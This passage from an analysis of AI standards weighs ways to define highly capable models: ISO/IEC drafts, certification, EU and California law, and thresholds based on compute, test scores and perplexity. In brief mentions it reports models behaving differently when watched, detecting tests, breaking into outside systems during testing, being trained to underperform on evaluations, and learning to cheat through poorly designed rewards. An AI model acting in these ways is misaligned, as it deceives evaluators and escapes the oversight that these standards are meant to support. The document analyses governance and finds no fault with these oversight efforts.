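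The standard will contain requirements as well as guidance. One of its main methods is red teaming, in which testers write prompts to provoke harmful or faulty answers. However, the proposal rules out quantitative details such as a minimum number of prompts. Two laboratories could therefore both conform to the standard even if one tries too few prompts to find a dangerous ability that the other finds. The ISO/IEC catalogue still lists the project at an early stage, so the committee could add quantitative details later.

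In another project, SC 42 writes about dangerous abilities without a category for the models that have them. An early draft of ISO's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* has an objective called "no catastrophic threat". Under it, the draft mentions easier access to information about chemical and biological weapons, and systems that find security flaws and write code to exploit them. A separate objective includes avoiding "uncontrollable model autonomy", for example in models that behave differently when people are watching.

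The draft uses "foundation model" without defining it and relies on the planned amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 for generative AI terms. A more basic problem is the wording of its "shall" sentences. One begins "Generated knowledge shall fully consider its influence on societal safety and stability", which gives no organisation a duty because the subject is knowledge. Naming the developer or provider as the subject would fix this, even without a definition of "foundation model".

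The project reached the committee draft stage in May 2026, according to ISO/IEC. The wording has probably changed since the early draft. The finished document will be guidance, so it will contain no requirements for an auditor to enforce.

### A profile on top of general standards

A profile adapts a general standard to a particular kind of AI. The profile by Barrett and colleagues, from the University of California, Berkeley, builds on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 23894. It takes its definition of "foundation model" from the 2021 Stanford paper and uses "general-purpose AI model" as a synonym. It defines "frontier models" as the largest and most capable of these, based on research papers and a Microsoft document.

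The profile adds steps that the general standards leave open or don't mention. Developers should:

- set limits on the risk they will tolerate
- use red teams to look for dangerous abilities
- keep track of important risks that nobody can measure yet
- consider whether a flaw in the model could cause failures in many products at once
- release a model in stages before making its weights downloadable, because they can't recall the copies afterwards

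The step on shared flaws covers the combined risk that can be missed when each product is analyzed separately. Under the profile's rule for dividing risk tasks, the model's developer is usually responsible for this step.

The profile also applies to research projects and to models that a company keeps for internal use. Barrett and colleagues reason that anyone with access to such a model could misuse it, whether or not it is for sale. The European risk management draft, by contrast, probably doesn't cover a research model with no planned product.

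But the profile is voluntary unless a contract or regulator makes it binding. Without that, a developer that skips the red teaming breaks no rule. The profile describes itself as "soft law", meaning norms that developers have incentives to follow and that regulators can draw on when they write binding rules. It also warns that best practice in this field is still at an early stage.

Borrowing definitions from law also carries the risk that the law will be revoked. The profile treats frontier models as roughly equivalent to the "dual-use foundation models" of Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in the same month the profile came out. This did little harm because the profile also explains "frontier model" in its own words.

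### One term, different models

Local definitions cause the most trouble when several documents use the same word. *Terms and definitions*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, credits its entry for "foundation model" to a US executive order. The entry repeats four of the order's five conditions for a dual-use foundation model, including the minimum of tens of billions of parameters, but omits the condition about dangerous abilities. The definition therefore still excludes small models, even though it no longer concerns danger.

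The Australian glossary credits its entry for "general-purpose AI" to ISO. The nearest entry in ISO/IEC 22989, for "general AI", requires satisfactory performance. The Australian entry omits that requirement and adds uses "unintended by developers".

Applied to the earlier examples, the three definitions of "foundation model" give different results:

| Model | ISO/IEC draft | Berkeley profile | Australian glossary |
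|---|---|---|---|
| Language, 1 billion parameters | Yes, if adaptable to many tasks | Yes, if adaptable to many tasks | No |
| Language, 8 billion parameters | Yes | Yes | No |
| Language, 405 billion parameters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protein, 100 billion parameters | Probably | Only if protein sequences count as broad data | Probably not |

The lack of a shared definition is mostly a nuisance in voluntary guidance, because a company can name the document whose definition it uses. It becomes a serious problem when one organisation relies on another's work. If a customer asks for evidence that a supplier has tested "all its foundation models", the supplier could leave out the 8 billion parameter model under the Australian definition and still answer truthfully. A shared definition would prevent that misunderstanding if the committees adopted it.

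### Certificates for model developers

ISO/IEC 42001 does not need a category of models because certificates go to organisations rather than models. CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), the European adoption from March 2026, applies to any organisation that provides or uses products or services that use AI systems, so a frontier developer and a shop with a customer service chatbot can both get certified.

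Anthropic (2025) announced in January that Schellman, an accredited certification company, had certified its AI management system. The announcement lists policies, testing and monitoring, transparency measures, and defined responsibilities. It does not name any certified model or give a level of capability. It mentions Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for managing risks from more capable models, as separate work.

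Public summaries of a certificate often omit its exact scope. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) describes ISO/IEC 42001 in general terms but doesn't list which of the company's activities the certificate covers. Anthropic lists the certificate in a support article on its commercial products, so it is unclear whether the certificate also covers unreleased research models. A customer who needs to know the scope can ask for the certificate and read its scope statement.

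Other companies are more specific:

- ServiceNow limits its certificate to the management system that supports its AI products, including tools that use other companies' models.
- Microsoft names Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot.
- Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, describe a certificate for the management system of IBM's Granite language models.

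IBM's ISO 42001 certificate is evidence only of how the company manages its AI. TechRepublic's *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* reports that the Granite 4.0 models themselves "are ISO 42001 certified". A buyer could easily mistake this for a judgement on the models and conclude that an independent laboratory had tested them for dangerous abilities.

#### What the certifiers check

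ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets rules for the companies that issue these certificates. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces many of them in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). A certifier must choose auditors who are competent in the client's technical areas. A note defines those areas by field, such as natural language processing, or by application, such as fraud detection. A spam filter and the most capable language model could therefore both come under natural language processing.

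A certifier must also set criteria for the knowledge needed to audit each client, so it could still require, for example, an auditor who understands tests for hacking ability. But the rules on technical areas don't prompt it to add such a requirement when a client's models become more capable.

The certifier's insurance requirement also reflects the focus on process. According to a note that NABCB reproduces, the insurance covers damage from an organisation's failure to meet its obligations under ISO/IEC 42001, not product liability.

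Checks on process can still be useful. ISO/IEC 42006 requires an audit team to be able to trace signs of serious incidents to the relevant parts of the management system. After Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests, auditors could have examined how the company supervised the partner that built the test environments, and they might have found a weakness that testing the model would not reveal. However, Anthropic had been certified for about a year when the January 2026 incident happened, so certification did not guarantee that such failures would be prevented.

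### A code with a category from the law

The AI Act already defined the models covered by the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, so the code didn't need an entry in a standards vocabulary. The Act's definitions also made it possible to limit the code's safety and security chapter to models with systemic risk, so that chapter can require much more than a standard for all models could.

The code has less legal effect than a harmonised standard because, according to the European Commission, the presumption of conformity is "unique to harmonised standards". If the developer of the 405 billion parameter model had followed a cited harmonised standard on risk assessment, the Commission would have to prove that the developer had not assessed the model's risks properly. The Commission would not bear that burden if the developer had followed only the code. A developer that follows neither must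 show that it complies by other adequate means.

The difference is smaller in practice. The Commission indicates in its guidelines that it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and that it may take those commitments into account when it sets fines. Providers also have no harmonised standard to follow instead, because the Commission hasn't requested one for these models. The code has a weaker effect because of that missing request, and a new entry in ISO/IEC 22989 wouldn't strengthen it.

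Relying on the law means accepting its boundaries. The code probably doesn't cover the protein model, for example, because the Act's category doesn't. A standards committee could include such models, but the code had to stay within the Act.

### What standards can offer under California's law

California's SB 53 applies to a legally defined category of developers and refers to standards without naming specific ones. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices.

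The law doesn't specify which standards to use. But a developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and the state can seek penalties if it doesn't. A voluntary standard can therefore become enforceable once a developer commits to following it, so the standard's wording can have legal consequences.

The existing documents offer such a developer a fair amount:

| Document | What a developer could take from it | What it would still have to decide |
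|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, responsibilities and outside audits | Which models need extra care |
| ISO/IEC 23894 and NIST's framework | Steps for finding and treating risks | How much risk is too much |
| EN 304 223 | Testing before release and protection of weights | Which dangerous abilities to test |
| Berkeley profile | Red teaming for dangerous abilities and staged release | Where to set its limits |

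SB 53 also requires the framework to explain how the developer sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The general standards don't supply those thresholds, and the Berkeley profile leaves developers to choose their own, so two companies could cite all these documents and still withhold their models at very different levels of hacking ability.

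## Writing a definition that standards could use

The ISO/IEC draft's entry for "foundation model" follows most of the rules for a sound definition, but it depends on a flawed entry for "AI model". A committee that wants a term for the most capable models should fix that entry first. It can then define the new class in words that won't become outdated and put any numerical thresholds in a separate document.

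### The rules applied to "foundation model"

Under ISO 704 and the ISO/IEC drafting rules, a definition should name the wider class the concept belongs to, state what sets the concept apart, be able to replace its term in a sentence, and contain no requirement. According to Sun and colleagues' summary, ISO 704 also rules out inessential features and definitions that only list examples.

The "foundation model" entry names a wider class (AI models), gives a distinguishing feature (a wide range of tasks) and contains no requirement. It covers training methods, which vary, in a note. The phrase "in one or more domains" excludes nothing, since every model works in at least one domain. It only clarifies that a single-domain model can qualify, which a note could do.

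Substitution exposes a bigger problem. Take this requirement:

> Before release, the developer shall test each foundation model.

With a shortened form of the definition in place of the term, it becomes:

> Before release, the developer shall test each AI model that can be used for a wide range of tasks.

The draft defines an AI model as a model "used in an AI system", so a second substitution gives:

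> Before release, the developer shall test each model used in an AI system that can be used for a wide range of tasks.

The wide range of tasks could now be either the model's or the system's. The travel company's booking assistant is a narrow system that contains a broad model, so the duty applies only if the range is the model's.

### Where the model ends and the system begins

Sun and colleagues propose two definitions each for "AI model" and "AI system", one to explain the concept and one to apply in practice. Conceptually, an AI model is the part of an AI system that does the central reasoning or supplies the knowledge, or that its developer intends for that role. In practice, for neural networks, it is "trained parameters and their architecture", where architecture means the exact specification of how the parameters turn inputs into outputs. An AI system is one or more models, an interface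 with an environment, and the configuration that connects the parts.

These definitions settle two odd cases from the ISO/IEC draft. A language model that has finished training is an AI model even if no product uses it. The street map in a route planner is not an AI model, because it has no trained parameters.

Fine-tuning is a harder test. If a company retrains every parameter of the 8-billion-parameter model on its customer conversations, the result is plainly a model. Many companies instead train a small add-on, an adapter, and leave the original parameters unchanged. Sun and colleagues count the adapter as part of the model, because it consists of trained parameters and does nothing by itself. They don't try to settle whether the combination is a new model with a new provider, so a rule such as the Commission's one-third threshold is still necessary.

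Tools are easier to classify. If the travel company connects its model to a flight search, a hotel database and a set of standing instructions, it changes the system but not the model, because none of these additions are trained parameters.

Tools can change what a model can do. A language model that only produces text can't enter a computer network, but it might be able to if it were given a command line. A definition based on capability therefore has to specify which tools the model has during testing, because otherwise a developer could test it without any.

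Sun and colleagues are less consistent about safety filters. They count some trained filters as part of the model, but later treat output filters as part of the system. Under their own rule, parts form one model if they produce an inference together and can't do so separately. A filter that sorts text into safe and unsafe works by itself, which suggests it is a second model inside the system.

They also count training data as part of the model. A committee that borrows their definition should leave that part out, because a duty to secure "the model" would otherwise extend to every document in the training set.

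Developers' own labels don't help much. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and switched to "system card" with GPT-4, while Google's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes safety filters in the product.

### Training compute

A compute threshold covers every very large training run, including those that produce models with abilities nobody has thought to test. It misses models that developers trained efficiently. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). These models probably fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, even though some of them advanced the frontier.

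Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs since June. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The article puts leading models at roughly 10^27, a hundred times higher. That figure and McCandlish's can both be right if some companies train more efficiently than others, as McCandlish believes Anthropic does. In that case, two equally capable models can fall on opposite sides of any compute threshold.

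Distillation is the easiest way to get around the compute threshold wherever the parent model's compute doesn't count toward it. Compute is still the simplest way to choose which models to test, but it is a poor definition of the most capable ones.

### Measured capability

Testing catches a distilled or efficiently trained model regardless of its training compute, but it misses abilities that nobody tests and gives results only after much of the training is over.

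A threshold on a single test also goes out of date. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, in 2020. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. A threshold of 85% would have picked out GPT-4 in 2023 but couldn't separate the leading models two years later. An index that combines many tests stays useful longer because its maintainers can add harder ones.

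A developer can game a test by using weak prompts, withholding tools or training the model to do badly. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports an argument by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, that a broad index discourages this because the developer must either sell a worse product or lie to auditors. The argument is convincing for general skills such as coding, but much less so for knowledge of weapons, because hardly any customers would notice if a model lacked it.

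### Designation by an authority

An authority can designate a model that no formula covers, such as a small distilled model that is excellent at hacking. But it will miss models it doesn't know about, and a developer can delay designation by keeping a model internal or supplying little information. According to 机器之心, Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. That would help if the evaluators could report their findings to the authority.

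Designation doesn't suit an international vocabulary, however. A standards committee has no power to designate models, and if it left the choice to national authorities, the same term would cover different models in different countries.

### Position relative to the leading models

A relative definition, such as "no more than five points below the best model on an index", is closest to the ordinary meaning of "frontier" and never needs a new number. But someone has to decide whether the best model can be an unreleased one. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as 机器之心 reports them:

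| Model | Score | Frontier if the best released model is the reference? | Frontier if Anthropic's best internal model is the reference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 186.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic internal model, September 2026 | 181.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 179.4 | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 177.4 | Yes | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 176.4 | Yes | No |
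| Claude Fable 5.1 | 174.6 | Yes | No |
| Claude Fable 5 | 169.9 | No | No |

Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public configuration, so GPT-6.2 Astra's score isn't strictly comparable. Even so, if internal models count, none of the released models in the table is at the frontier.

The relative definition also excludes dangerous models once newer ones surpass them. If Anthropic released its November model, Fable 5.2 would leave the category that day, though its abilities had not changed. A company could therefore free an older model from duties by releasing a new one, and continue to sell both.

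### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested another measure of capability in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For a text of N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log(probability the model gave to each actual next token)

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers also call the logarithm of perplexity "pretraining loss" when they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

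Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. Perplexity is useful because it puts general progress into one number, it doesn't saturate as quickly as most tests, and developers can calculate it before the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its results.

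Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss "an excellent research tool" but gave three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
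| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was clearly more capable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also have similar scores, though they came out almost three years apart.

A fixed perplexity threshold would gradually admit more capable models. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates this drift for reasoning models that anyone can download. At a given perplexity, their capability scores rose about half as fast as those of the best such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

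Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can make perplexity look worse and lose almost nothing, since customers don't pay for low perplexity. For example, the developer could change the end of pretraining in a way that reinforcement learning later makes up for. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because a flawed shared limit could be improved over time.

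Companies' figures are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers its perplexity per token. Measuring per character on a shared set of texts would remove that distortion, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could put the set together fairly easily.

The third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less, with misbehaviour scores falling from 3.19 for the weakest to 2.67 for the strongest. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because the strongest model was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested.

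That objection matters less for a definition than for a limit, because a developer has less reason to change how it trains its models if crossing the threshold only means running more tests. The first two objections apply to both uses, so perplexity would work better as an early sign that a model needs testing than as the definition of a highly capable model.

### How long a definition has to last

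CEN/CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023/prA1* records that the generative AI amendment became an approved European project on 4 May 2024. Publication is forecast for 17 March 2027, a little over 34 months later.

The evaluation organisation METR measures AI progress by the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model can complete half the time. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the amendment's development would span:

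34 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 9.4 doublings, or an increase of about 700 times

The rate probably didn't hold for the whole period. Epoch AI found that METR's trend sped up by 40% in October 2024, several months after the project began. In 2025 METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months, which would give nearly five doublings, or about a 29-fold increase. Even that growth is far too large for a fixed threshold to remain useful. GPT-4o came out nine days after the project's approval and scored 127 on Anthropic's index. If SC 42 had set a threshold of 125 that month to identify the leading models, every model in the earlier table of Claude and GPT scores would now exceed it by more than 40 points.

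Perplexity has also been changing quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's published figures, which come from a sample of its own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's unreleased November model is at 0.732, so at the recent rate the company would reach that range in two and a half to four months, at about the time the amendment is due.

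### Whether to define "frontier" at all

There are good reasons to leave "frontier model" out of ISO/IEC 22989. The models the term refers to change every few months, and experts disagree about whether it implies danger or only high capability. Legislatures can define the term themselves, as California and New York have done, and a conflicting ISO/IEC entry would confuse companies that have to follow both. Sun and colleagues draw on legal scholarship to argue that a definition should set the outer boundary of a concept and leave risk tiers to documents that are easier to revise.

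That last argument also supports a different solution, in which a vocabulary defines a stable concept, "a model that reaches a listed level of capability", and a smaller body updates the list of levels. ISO already handles country codes this way. ISO 3166 sets out how the codes work, and a maintenance agency changes individual codes without waiting for a new edition.

A shared list would prevent two standards from using the same term for different models. It would also let a few experts change companies' duties without a full vote of national bodies, so each change should have published reasons and a transition period. With those safeguards, an entry seems better than none, provided it avoids the word "frontier". Sun and colleagues recommend coining a new term when no existing one fits, and "frontier" already has a legal meaning in two states.

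### A sample entry

The draft below combines Sun and colleagues' two definitions of an AI model and adds two new terms:

> **AI model** <machine learning>
> computational construct that consists of trained parameters and the architecture needed to use them for inference
>
> **listed capability level**
> combination of an ability, a test of that ability and a minimum score in the current capability list
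>
> **high-capability AI model**
> AI model that, without safeguards and with commonly available tools, can reach a listed capability level
>
> Note 1 to entry: Safeguards include refusals that the model learned in training.
>
> Note 2 to entry: A model can qualify whatever its intended purpose, and whether or not an AI system uses it.

The main entry's definition can replace the term in a sentence. "The developer shall protect from theft the parameters of each high-capability AI model" becomes a duty to protect the parameters of each AI model that, without safeguards and with commonly available tools, can reach a listed capability level. The duty does not cover the equation y = 3 + 7x, which is still an AI model but will never reach a listed level.

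The entry doesn't specify which models a developer must test. A requirements standard would do that, for example by requiring tests for any model that:

- took more than 10^25 FLOP to train
- took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, mostly on biological sequences
- learned from the outputs of a high-capability AI model
- exceeds a set score on a cheap general test

The earlier worked cases then come out as follows, if the list covers hacking and the design of dangerous proteins:

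| Model | Must the developer test it? | High-capability AI model? |
|---|---|---|
| Language, 1 billion parameters | Only if distilled from a high-capability model or unusually good on the general test | Probably not, unless distillation passed on a listed ability |
| Language, 8 billion parameters | Same as above | Probably not |
| Language, 405 billion parameters | Yes, because of its compute | Probably not, if the levels reflect late 2026 |
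| Language, 1 trillion parameters | Yes, because of its compute | Yes, if it reaches either level |
| Protein, 100 billion parameters | Yes, because of its biological training data | Yes, if it can design dangerous proteins well enough |
| Weather | No | No |

Covering the protein model is the biggest change from EU and state law, which exclude it no matter how dangerous it is. A research model with no planned product can qualify too. If a company trains a model to stop refusing harmful requests, the model's classification should stay the same, because the original test already disregarded refusals. The travel assistant is a system, so it can't qualify, but the model inside it can, and that model's developer is responsible for protecting its parameters.

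A security company's model for breaking into clients' networks would meet the definition even though its purpose is legitimate. This is acceptable because a requirements standard can allow such a model under controlled access.

The capability list would be harder to write than the entry. A published test of whether a model can design dangerous proteins could help someone design them, and developers could train their models to fail any test they had seen. The public list would therefore have to name some tests without printing their contents, and a trusted laboratory would have to run them, so other laboratories couldn't easily check its results.
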